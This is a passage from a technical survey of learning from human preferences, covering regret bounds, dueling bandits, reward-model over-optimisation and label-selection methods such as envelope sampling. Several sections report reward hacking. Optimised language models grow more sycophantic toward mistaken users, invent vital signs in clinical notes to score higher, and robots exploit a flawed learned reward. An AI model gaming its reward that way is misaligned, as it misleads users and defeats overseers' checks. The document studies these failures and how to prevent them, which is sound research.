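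Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, improves the opponent, the policy that supplies the second response, in stages. It keeps the opponent fixed during each stage and then replaces it with the policy that the stage produced. A policy that reliably beats a weak opponent must be better by at least a fixed amount, so about R stages are enough to reach good opponents. The number of comparisons needed for a loss of at most ε is proportional to R⁷/ε². The loss is relative to the best policy without a penalty, a more demanding benchmark than the KL-regularised optimum. The improvement over exponential bounds may not matter until R is large, though. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and exp(R) is 22,000, and R⁷ becomes smaller only when R exceeds about 21.

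SE-POPO's gains were small in experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and an automatic judge. After three rounds of training, its win rate on new prompts was 73.3 per cent, compared with 73.0 for XPO and 72.4 for a method without deliberate exploration. Another test supported the explanation based on weak opponents. Between the second and third rounds, the win rate over the base model rose from 87 to 91 per cent when both responses came from the latest policy, but only to 89 per cent when one came from the base policy. In the latter case, the distribution of rewards hardly changed.

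Some newer methods still have the exponential factor. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to keep a policy from dropping responses after too little evidence. They add a bonus that is larger for pairs that differ in ways past comparisons have not covered. In theory, the bonus includes a factor of up to 4 × exp(S), or about 88,000 for S = 10, where S is an upper limit on differences in reward. In practice, they set the size of the bonus from past data instead.

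Better opponents make comparisons more useful for finding a good policy, but fewer of those comparisons involve poor responses. Once the opponent is good, a learner like SE-POPO rarely compares two bad answers, and its regret guarantee doesn't require it to learn which is worse.

### Simple regret and best-policy identification

Agnihotri and colleagues, who prefer simple regret to these cumulative measures because developers judge the finished model, also give an algorithm for minimising it. The algorithm, PSPL, looks for the best policy in tasks with several steps, such as a conversation. People compare whole trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions. PSPL starts with beliefs based on an existing set of comparisons and then repeats these steps:

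1. Draw two possible versions of the task from the current beliefs, each with its own reward and its own rules for how actions lead from one situation to the next.
2. Work out the best policy for each version and run both policies.
3. Ask which of the two trajectories is better, and update the beliefs.

PSPL compares two policies that are both plausible candidates for the best, so it doesn't waste questions on obviously poor ones. At the end, it recommends the best policy for the most probable version of the task.

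After K comparisons, the algorithm's simple regret is at most on the order of √(S²AH³/K), where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. But even a task with 10 situations, 4 actions and 10 steps needs about 400,000 comparisons before the expression falls to 1, and a language model can face far more situations. The bound is also smaller when the existing dataset is larger or its labeller is more reliable. In simulations on two small control tasks, regret fell as the labeller became more competent.

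PSPL doesn't fit paid annotation perfectly. It needs a new answer before it can choose its next pair, but Agnihotri and colleagues themselves stress that labels usually arrive in batches. A guarantee about the final policy also doesn't cover trajectories that no plausible best policy would produce. PSPL may finish without determining how bad those are, or which of them people would mind least.

### Choosing outputs before collecting labels

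A developer can avoid the wait between answers by choosing all the outputs first. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its algorithm, REGIME, first learns how the environment responds to actions, without human feedback. It then repeatedly searches for two policies whose average features differ in a way that earlier pairs have not covered, and adds them to a list. People compare the resulting trajectories only after REGIME has run all the chosen policies, so they can work through the whole batch in parallel.

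This exploration is reward-agnostic, because the choice of outputs doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. If the features of a summary were length, tone and technical detail, the algorithm would select pairs that differ in each of them, even if readers turned out not to care about tone. A developer can then use the same outputs to learn several rewards, for example by showing one set of summaries to doctors and later to patients.

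With d features, REGIME needs on the order of κ²d²/ε² labels to find a policy within ε of the best, ignoring the number of steps and some other factors. For an earlier method that Zhan and colleagues compare it with, the number of labels also grows in proportion to the number of actions and the square of the number of situations. REGIME still has to explore all those situations, but it does so without asking people about them.

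κ is one divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible differences in reward, so it still grows exponentially with the reward range. κ² is about 23,000 if trajectories can differ in reward by 5, and about 490 million if they can differ by 10. Zhan and colleagues suggest comparing single actions instead of whole trajectories where possible. The relevant range is then how much worse one action can be than the best one, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. This can be much smaller than the total reward of a trajectory.

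Of these approaches, reward-agnostic exploration comes closest to identifying the whole objective, because it covers every direction in which the policies' features can differ. It uses labels to learn preferences that may never affect a decision, which decision-focused methods avoid. Like other methods that start from a list of features, it misses preferences about anything not on the list, such as the accuracy of the summaries.

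## Optimising a learned reward beyond the outputs it was checked on

Suppose 99 per cent of the summaries that a base policy writes are sound and 1 per cent contain an invented quotation. People who check the quotation would rate such a summary 1 unit below a sound one on the reward scale, but the learned reward rates it 1 unit above. Under the base policy this mistake hardly matters, because only about one comparison in 50 includes an invented quotation.

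KL-regularised optimisation multiplies the weight of these summaries by exp(β), where β is the optimisation pressure. Their share rises to 2.7 per cent at β = 1, 36 per cent at β = 4 and 80 per cent at β = 6. As their share grows, the average learned reward rises and the average true reward falls. At β = 6, most users see one of these summaries because of an error that did almost no harm under the base policy.

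Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or fell. At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the learned reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Regret guarantees that assume good coverage do not cover this problem.

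### Regret, reward error and coverage

Dandapanthula and colleagues study a developer with a cheap judge, such as a language model that scores outputs, and enough money for expert labels on a few of them. The experts score single outputs instead of comparing pairs. The developer uses their labels to correct the judge and then optimises the base policy against the corrected reward r. If h is the true reward, the regret of the resulting policy is at most

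(β/2) × C × V

V is the reward error on the labelled outputs, measured as the variance of r − h over the distribution they came from. The coverage factor C compares the probability that a policy gives an output with the probability of drawing that output for labelling. It is the largest ratio of the first probability to the second, over all outputs and all policies on the path between the optimum for r and the optimum for h.

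The proof follows the path that the optimised policy takes as the reward changes gradually from r to h. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimised policy, so the policy moves only to the extent that the error varies across the outputs it currently produces. Adding up these movements shows that regret is exactly β times a weighted sum of the error variances along the path. The weights add up to one half, so regret is at most β/2 times the largest of these variances.

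Those variances are over the optimised policies' outputs, which may be quite different from the labelled ones. But if a policy produces no output more than C times as often as the labelling distribution does, its error variance is at most C times V.

In the example with invented quotations, suppose the labels come from the base policy and the mistake goes uncorrected. V is then 0.04 at every pressure:

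| Pressure β | Share with invented quotations | Coverage factor C | Upper bound on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 6.9 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 36% | 36 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 80% | 80 | 9.5 | 1.3 |

The bound is loose, but it correctly grows as optimisation moves the policy away from the outputs on which the reward was checked. A developer who checked the reward only on base-policy samples would find the same small error in every row.

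If half of the labelled summaries contained invented quotations, the coverage factor at β = 4 would be 2 instead of 36. The uncorrected error would be 1 instead of 0.04, so the bound would be no lower at first. But the first few labels would expose the mistake, and the developer could correct it.

### How many labels it takes to find rare bad outputs

To work out how many labels this requires, Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple model. It has one good output, which stands for many equally good ones, and K bad outputs. The base policy produces bad outputs with total probability ε, divided equally among them. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for each bad one, but the judge gives every bad output a positive score. Labelling an output corrects the judge's score for that output only.

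The developer therefore has to label all K bad outputs. Even if every label fell on a randomly chosen bad output, with K = 100, labelling all 100 would take about 519 labels on average, because later draws mostly repeat earlier ones. If the outputs are sampled from the base policy and ε is 1 per cent, only one sample in 100 is bad, and the average rises to about 51,900. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that, in general, any labelling distribution needs at least on the order of K log K labels, and the base policy needs about 1/ε times as many.

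Finding most of the bad outputs may not be enough. If the developer has labelled 99 of the 100 but the judge still scores the last one at 1, the optimised policy at β = 10 produces that output 69 per cent of the time, compared with once in 10,000 draws for the base policy.

Assuming that a label corrects only one output often makes the problem look harder than it is. If all the bad outputs share a recognisable fault, such as an invented quotation, one or two labels might correct the judge on all of them, though the developer still has to come across the fault first.

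### Envelope sampling

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose choosing the labelled outputs according to what later optimisation might produce. Their method, envelope sampling, has five steps:

1. Optimise the base policy against the current judge.
2. Set limits on how far the true reward may differ from the judge's scores. One limit applies to the typical difference and the other to the largest gap between the errors on any two outputs.
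3. For each output, work out the highest probability it could have under a policy optimised for any reward within those limits. These highest probabilities form the envelope.
4. Draw outputs for labelling in proportion to the envelope.
5. Correct the judge with the labels, and optimise the base policy again.

When the second limit, S, is the one that binds, the envelope has a simple form. An output with probability s under the judge-optimised policy could reach a probability of

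s / (s + (1 − s) × exp(−βS))

With β = 4 and S = 3, an output that the judge-optimised policy produces once in 10,000 draws could reach 94 per cent, which makes it nearly as likely to receive a label as the most common output. One produced once in a billion draws could reach only 0.02 per cent, so the method mostly ignores it.

Sampling outputs in proportion to their envelope values minimises the worst coverage factor over all rewards within the limits. The worst ratio for any output is its envelope value divided by its probability of being drawn, and envelope sampling makes this ratio equal for all outputs. Any other distribution draws some output less often, which raises the ratio for that output.

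A language model has too many possible outputs to list, so in practice the developer samples from the judge-optimised policy and keeps rarer outputs with higher probability. This can be very wasteful. In small simulations at β = 2, retaining one output took an expected 240,000 draws in one setting and 13 million in another. The alternative is to fine-tune the model with a bonus for rare outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues showed that this can work on problems small enough to enumerate, but have not yet demonstrated a version that scales to language models.

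The method also can't distinguish a harmless rare output from a harmful one before someone labels it. In simulations with four bad outputs that the judge overrated by different amounts, removing more than 90 per cent of the regret took 16 labels when there was one good output and 64 when there were 13. The guarantee holds only if the true reward lies within the chosen limits, which a developer usually can't check.

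### Agreeing with a mistaken user

The first experiment tested the theory under nearly ideal conditions. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. The researchers gave it a factual note supporting the right answer and let it choose only between that answer and the user's. It chose the user's 3.1 per cent of the time. They instructed the judge, another copy of the same model, to reward agreement with the user.

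With only two possible answers, Dandapanthula and colleagues could compute the optimised policy exactly. At β = 4, optimising against the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 37.7 per cent. They then replaced the judge's score with the true reward for each labelled answer. The error rates after 64 labels, averaged over 58 questions, were:

| Pressure β | No labels | Labels from the base policy | Labels from the envelope |
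|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| 2 | 13% | 12% | 7% |
| 4 | 38% | 37% | 20% |
| 8 | 90% | 87% | 47% |

Labels from the base policy made little difference at any pressure, since only 3 per cent of them were for wrong answers, compared with half of the envelope labels. After 256 labels at β = 4, the error rate was still above 33 per cent with base-policy labels and 2.1 per cent with envelope labels. Labelling every answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base policy, a ratio close to the 1/ε predicted by the model of rare bad outputs.

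The judge's fault was built in deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real judges have it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how the fault could arise unintentionally. Comparison data produce a learned reward biased towards agreement, and optimisation then amplifies the bias. The paper's remedy is to choose, among policies that agree with users no more than the model did before training, the one closest to the optimised policy.

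### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

The second experiment was closer to ordinary practice. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients. A larger one, Qwen3-8B, scored the notes for completeness, including whether they recorded vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. It gave full marks to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures, although the doctor in the transcript had said only that the vital signs looked normal.

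For each method, the researchers labelled eight notes. GPT-5.6 Terra served as the expert, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's instructions in the light of the labels. They then trained the note-writing model on the revised judge's preferences. Each figure after the start comes from 192 notes across three runs:

| Training updates | Three or more invented vital signs, base-policy labels | Three or more invented vital signs, envelope labels | Quality, base-policy labels | Quality, envelope labels |
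|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

There was no difference between the two judges after 32 updates, but a difference appeared with further training. The original judge's completeness score kept rising in both cases, and rose slightly more with base-policy labels, so a developer who watched only that score would have preferred the worse model.

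A sample of eight notes from the base policy had only about a 12 per cent chance of including one with three or more invented vital signs. The revised instructions based on these notes discouraged invention, but typically by reducing the score for the affected item. The instructions based on envelope samples gave that item zero if any figure was invented.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the difference after 128 updates runs from 5 to 41 percentage points, and much of the harm came from one run, in which 26 of 64 notes had three or more invented vital signs. No physician reviewed the notes. The theory assumes an exact optimum, and the training departed from this because the model learned from only 32 pairs of notes per run. A single run on an earlier set of models gave similar results, with rates of 17.4 per cent for base-policy labels and 0.2 per cent for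 envelope labels. On the main models, envelope labels prevented damage but improved quality over the untrained model by no more than 0.015, which is within the margin of error.

### Labelling the optimised policy's own outputs

Someone who cares only about regret can reasonably reply that the developer doesn't need to foresee which outputs will matter. The developer can repeatedly optimise the policy, label its new outputs and retrain the reward. The only unlearned preferences that need to be learned are those that optimisation has made important, and the outputs relevant to them will be common in the next batch.

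*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes this loop as a game. One player fits a reward to all the human data so far, and the other trains a policy that finds the reward's largest exploitable error. People then label the exploit, and the next reward has to account for it.

An appendix by Dandapanthula and colleagues tests a single round of this approach and largely supports it. In the trivia task, 256 labels on the judge-optimised policy's own answers reduced the error rate to 4.8 per cent, not far from the 2.1 per cent for the envelope. In the clinical task, after 64 updates, they did at least as well as envelope labels:

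| Source of the labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, of 192 | Quality | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 29 | 0.589 | 6.7 |
| Judge-optimised policy | 1 | 0.680 | 3.6 |
| Envelope | 4 | 0.666 | 4.6 |

The researchers set the limits so that envelope sampling kept about 80 per cent of the notes it drew from the judge-optimised policy, and the two better methods shared 17 of their 24 labelled notes. So this experiment supports looking beyond the base policy, but not the extra weight that envelope sampling puts on rare outputs.

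That weight matters when the judge overrates several outputs by different amounts. In one simulation, the judge gave four equally bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 2, the optimised policy produced the first 99.7 per cent of the time and the second about once in 400 draws, so a batch of 64 labels usually covered only the first. Regret was about 4.0 without labels and still above 3.4 after 64, whereas envelope labels brought it below 0.2. Mixing in samples from the base policy didn't help.

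Further rounds would help in this example. Once the developer corrects the first score, the next policy produces the second bad output 96 per cent of the time, and so on. But each round needs new labels and another training run, and a real judge may have far more than four faults.

The loop is worse at correcting a judge that underrates good outputs, because the optimised policy rarely produces them. Envelope sampling puts some weight back on those outputs, and labels kept from earlier rounds can also help.

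### What happens over several rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop for four rounds, adding comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each. The policy had 410 million parameters and the learned rewards had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the labellers. The KL penalty was extremely weak, equivalent to a β of 10,000 in the notation used here.

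Relabelling helped. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at the same distance. The gains faded after about three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained whatever the researchers tried.

Training each new reward on all the comparisons so far made the loop more reliable. Training on only the latest batch, or on a fixed-size sample from all batches, also improved on a single round, but by less. Restarting the policy from its original version each time also helped. A policy that instead continued from its latest version, with sampled comparisons, over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its outputs had lost variety, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new policies worked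 better on average, but it couldn't recover the runs that had gone badly wrong.

If the loop converged, optimising against the final reward, labelling the results and retraining would leave that reward unchanged. Wolf and colleagues point out that the known conditions for steady convergence generally don't hold. One condition is that a small change in the reward must cause only a small change in what the policy produces. But at β = 50, adding 0.1 to the reward of one response multiplies its odds by about 150.

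Relabelling can also happen during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a second language model reads the outputs that training is reinforcing, looks for new exploits and writes a penalty for each one. The penalties take effect within the same run. This replaces most of the human labelling, but it depends on the second model detecting the exploits.

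No version of the loop finds exploits that are too rare to appear in the sample. If a policy gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests, a sample of 1,000 labelled answers has a 1 per cent chance of including one, while a service that handles a billion requests will give about 10,000 of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast such behaviour at up to 1,000 times the volume they had tested.

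### Which errors matter

Not every error in a learned reward becomes costly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, consider a reward that scores outputs on the right scale but puts some of them in the wrong order. They express the true reward of an output as its rank among the base policy's outputs, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Their formula gives the average true reward after optimisation when the learned reward exactly reverses the order of the top or bottom half:

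| Pressure β | Correct order | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Under weak optimisation, the two errors matter about equally. Under strong optimisation, the order of the bottom half no longer matters, because the policy hardly ever produces anything from it. This supports the regret minimiser's view that preferences among poor options can stay unlearned, as long as the learned reward keeps those options at the bottom. A learned reward that gives an invented quotation a high score doesn't meet that condition.

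The best outputs are also rare under the base policy, so samples from it contain few of the comparisons that matter. Zhang and colleagues therefore took responses from stronger models and asked GPT-4.1 to describe what distinguished them. A language model then scored outputs against a rubric, or list of criteria, built from these descriptions. On medical prompts, a policy trained with rubrics written from the prompt alone won 21.7 per cent of comparisons against a stronger model. Adding distinctions between two good responses raised this to 22.4 per cent, and using four diverse pairs of excellent responses raised it to 34.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons, so the gain may partly reflect its preferences.

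A rubric can also leave out something important. In a medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges of the same kind without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. Checking the criteria more accurately would not have solved this, because the rubric had no criteria for the missing qualities.

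An overrated output can do damage without scoring highest. Under weak optimisation pressure, an output becomes more common whenever its learned reward is above the policy's current average. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that if a bad output scores above that average but below the best output, training can stall near the bad output.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in robots. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using a learned reward called Robometer that scores camera images. The arm's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer and failed the task also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success instead raised the two rates by 13.9 and 1.6 points. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent after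 training with Robometer.

The usual checks did not reveal the problem. Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that got nowhere, which are easy to recognise. It scored a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54 per cent of the time. Opening the wrong drawer scored far above the average attempt, so training replaced aimless attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer openings.

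The developer didn't need rare samples to find this problem, because the untrained policy already made the mistake in 14.1 per cent of attempts. Luo and colleagues predicted before training which mistakes would become more common, by comparing the scores of the mistakes with the scores of the attempts they might replace. In a block-stacking task, they predicted that the policy would stack the wrong block more often in one of three arrangements. Training raised the rate of this mistake from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

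### How far to optimise on a given number of comparisons

Instead of looking for more errors, a developer can optimise less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The improvement over the base policy is then at most

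σ × √(2 × min(D, log(1 + 2pM)))

where D is the allowed KL divergence from the base policy, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The learner knows nothing about the others, and the best of n normal draws is only about σ√(2 log n) above average.

With p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow at most 5.4. The useful distance from the base policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling that distance requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons from a large reward model, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best achievable reward when the labels had no noise. A plain logarithm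 fitted almost as well in several cases.

The formula assumes that someone chooses the pairs before seeing any answers, so it doesn't apply directly to repeated relabelling. It also describes an average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a limit on KL divergence may fail if the errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough. Some policies near the base policy then have an arbitrarily high learned reward but are no better than it. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, and with light tails a weaker KL penalty can still lead to real improvement.

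Stopping early would have worked well in the clinical experiment. After 32 updates, the model trained with base-policy labels had a quality of 0.663, almost the same as the best result with envelope labels, and its notes contained few invented vital signs. But the developer would have needed expert labels on those notes to know when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in true reward, along with bounds on the remaining regret.

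*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies similar reasoning to much more capable systems. It gives conditions under which a system that acts simply or at random can safely pursue a fixed, slightly wrong objective, but a sufficiently capable system pursuing the same objective tends to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes.

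## Withdrawn options, new tasks and irreversible mistakes

Harder optimisation can expose errors in a learned reward even if the options and the task stay the same. Missing preferences can also start to matter without any extra optimisation if the best option disappears, someone reuses the reward for a different task, or the system faces a choice where a mistake can't be undone.

### Losing the best option

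In the earlier example, option 1 beats options 2 and 3 with probability 0.7. If option 2 beats option 3 with probability q = 0.6, a learner that minimises strong regret over a million rounds becomes almost certain that option 1 is the best, but it may compare 2 with 3 only about eight times. If option 1 then disappears, as when a restaurant closes or a drug runs out, the learner has to choose between 2 and 3.

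To find out which is better with a 1 per cent chance of error, the learner needs evidence of log 100, or 4.61. Each comparison of 2 with 3 yields 0.0201, so it needs about 229 comparisons. (This figure is cautious. A learner that already knew the size of the gap could take a majority vote over about 130.) The regret depends on when the learner makes them:

| When the learner compares 2 with 3 | Regret per comparison | Regret from 229 comparisons |
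|---|---|---|
| While option 1 is available | 0.20 | 46 |
| After option 1 has gone | 0.05 | 11 |

Once option 1 is withdrawn, option 2 is the best remaining option, so only option 3 adds to the regret, and its gap of 0.1 counts at half weight.

Waiting therefore adds a quarter as much regret, and option 1 may never disappear. Comparing options 2 and 3 early adds the average of their gaps to option 1, while comparing them late adds half the gap between them. Under strong stochastic transitivity, option 3's gap to option 1 is at least as large as its gap to option 2, so waiting never adds more regret, whatever the exact numbers.

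But waiting works only if people keep answering questions, and many systems stop learning at deployment. A learner that has only eight comparisons, and tosses a coin if they are tied, picks option 3 about 29 per cent of the time and then loses 0.1 on every use. The average loss is 0.029 per use, so learning early makes up for its 46 units of regret after about 1,600 uses. If people will use the system a million times after option 1 disappears, learning early is worthwhile even if the chance of its disappearing is only 1 in 600.

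A language model trained with a KL penalty copes better when an option is withdrawn. In the example with three styles of summary, people comparing samples from the optimal policy at β = 10 would compare B with C about 3,800 times in a million rounds, and 81 comparisons are enough to order them by the same 1 per cent standard. If the developer then blocked style A and rescaled the remaining probabilities, the model would produce B about 90 per cent of the time.

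Withdrawing option 1 from the four-option cycle leaves three options that beat one another in a circle, so no Condorcet winner remains. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the developer first has to decide what "best" means for these three.

### When options come and go

*Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Sleeping* (Saha and Gaillard, 2021) studies the general problem, in which the set of available options can change every round. The learner sees which options are available, compares two of them, and incurs regret relative to the best available one. The paper assumes that the options have a consistent order, so every set has a best member. "Adversarial" means that the guarantees must hold for any sequence of available sets.

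They prove that for some such sequence, expected regret is at least on the order of

log T × Σ 1/Δ(i, j)

where the sum runs over every pair of options and Δ(i, j) is the gap between them. Without withdrawals, the corresponding sum has only one term per loser. In the example with q = 0.6, it rises from 1/0.2 + 1/0.2 = 10 to 20, because the pair of losers adds 1/0.1. The difference grows with the number of options. With 100 options and a gap of 0.1 between every pair, it rises from 990 to 49,500.

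The proof uses a sequence that offers only options 1 and 2 for a long stretch, then only 1 and 3, and so on through every pair. The order matters because knowing that option 1 beats both 2 and 3 doesn't help the learner choose between 2 and 3, so it has to learn each pair separately. If it leaves any pair unlearned, an adversary can offer only that pair from then on, and regret grows in proportion to T.

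One of Saha and Gaillard's algorithms adapts RMED, which keeps a running total of the evidence against each option. Their version counts only evidence from rivals that are currently available. Option 2's many defeats by option 1 rule it out while option 1 is available, but the algorithm ignores them once option 1 is gone, and option 2 becomes a candidate again. The algorithm's expected regret exceeds the lower bound by at most a factor on the order of the number of options, and it matches the bound when all gaps are equal. In simulations with ten options, regret was lower when options tended to appear in separate groups than when the groups overlapped, because separate groups gave the learner fewer combinations to deal with.

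The choice of regret measure can hide this kind of loss. In *One Arrow, Two Kills*, Gaillard, Saha and Dan (2022) give an example in which three options have numerical losses of 1, 2 and 3. Options 1 and 2 are available in the first half of the run, and options 2 and 3 in the second half. A learner that chooses option 1 and then option 3 makes the wrong choice in every round of the second half.

One common measure compares the learner with each fixed option over the rounds in which that option was available. Against option 2, the learner gains 1 per round in the first half and loses 1 per round in the second, so its regret is zero. Against the best available option in each round, its regret is T/2. The measure that Gaillard and colleagues propose also detects the mistake. For every pair of options, it calculates how much less the learner would have lost by choosing the second whenever it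 chose the first and the second was available. Here, choosing option 2 instead of option 3 would have reduced the loss by T/2.

Their algorithm for comparisons keeps this kind of regret on the order of √T in the worst case, which improves on the earlier paper's T^(2/3). The constants are large, though. With ten options and a million rounds, the stated bound is about 1.4 million, even though regret cannot exceed half a million. *Regret Analysis of Sleeping Competing Bandits* (2026) studies a related problem in which players must be matched with options and both can be absent. It also finds that changing availability raises the lower bound on regret by a factor equal to the number of options.

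All these guarantees for comparisons assume that people's preferences between two options don't depend on what else is available. Gaillard and colleagues give the example of an online shop where one ingredient of a recipe becomes less useful if another is out of stock. In their simulations of such cases, the regret of methods that learn one fixed order of the options grew in proportion to T. A learner that had identified the whole preference matrix before any item sold out would have the same problem.

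### Surprises across a series of tasks

A similar question arises when a system applies what it learned in one task to another, because a preference that made no difference in the first task may determine the best behaviour in the second. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from someone's behaviour. In each task, the agent knows part of the reward, such as points for parking a car. It has to learn the rest, which reflects the person's standing preferences, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

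For each task, the agent proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, this counts as a surprise, and the person demonstrates the best policy. Amin and colleagues give a method for which the total number of surprises is at most

2d(d + 1) × log(4√d/ε)

where d is the number of unknown components of the reward, each between −1 and 1. For tasks with 11 states, one of which serves as the zero point, d is 10. At ε = 0.1, the agent surprises the person at most 1,065 times, whether it faces ten thousand tasks or ten billion. Making the standard ten times stricter raises the limit only to about 1,570.

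The method keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, that contains every reward still under consideration. The agent acts as if the reward at the centre were correct. When the agent's policy surprises the person, the policy they demonstrate is better under the true reward but no better under the central one. The agent therefore cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, discards the half inconsistent with the demonstration, and draws a new ellipsoid around the rest. For d = 10, each new ellipsoid has at least 4.4 per cent less volume than the last. The cuts never remove rewards very close to the true one, so the volume can't shrink forever, which limits the number of surprises.

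Amin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method encounters on the order of d × log(1/ε) surprises. They construct a series of tasks in which each choice depends on one component of the reward and the agent can do no better than guess.

The agent may stop surprising the person without having identified the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can copy one demonstration forever and learn nothing about preferences that would matter in other tasks. Amin and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If no possible task could make the agent err by more than ε, its estimate of every component of the reward is within ε of the truth. Low regret therefore amounts to identification only if it holds on every possible task, not just the tasks so far.

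The result requires the person to notice every serious shortfall and demonstrate perfectly, since one wrong demonstration can lead the agent to discard the true reward. If the person shows only a single run of a policy instead of the full policy, the bound on surprises grows roughly as d²/ε². The bound also limits only the number of surprises, not the harm each one does.

### Training a new policy on an old reward

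A learned reward can fail when reused to train a new policy, even if the task doesn't change. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a policy and a reward together, using simulated comparisons based on a known true reward. They then froze the learned reward, used it to train a new, randomly initialized policy, and measured that policy's performance under the true reward.

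One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling, from a total of 1 million time steps to 8 million, without changing the number of comparisons. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. More training made the original policy better but the new policies worse. A developer who evaluated only the original policy would have chosen the reward that was least useful for training a new policy.

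McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons had become too one-sided. As the policy improved, it produced mostly good behaviour, so the comparisons included little of the transition from bad to good. The original policy had already made that transition and didn't need a reward to guide it. A new policy starts by moving at random, and the learned reward was trained on little data about that kind of behaviour.

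This qualifies Zhang and colleagues' earlier result that the order of poor outputs hardly matters under strong optimisation. Their formula assumes an exact optimum, which depends only on the final scores. A policy that learns by trial and error also needs the reward to distinguish bad behaviour from slightly less bad behaviour, or it may never reach good behaviour.

A smaller experiment showed a different kind of failure. The environment had two rooms joined by a doorway, and the true reward was for staying in the inner one. The original policy seldom left that room, so comparisons provided little information about the outer room, and the reward network sometimes gave places there very high scores by accident. Some of the new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns close to zero. Averaging the scores of five networks reduced these accidental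 high scores. All the new policies then did at least as well as the originals, which performed about the same as before.

McKinney and colleagues caution that these tasks are simple and that the same remedies may not work at larger scale. In the two-room environment, longer training between rounds of labelling didn't make the problem significantly worse. They acknowledge that someone who needs only a passable policy for the original environment can keep the policy and discard the reward, but in their view such a method has learned a policy and not a reward.

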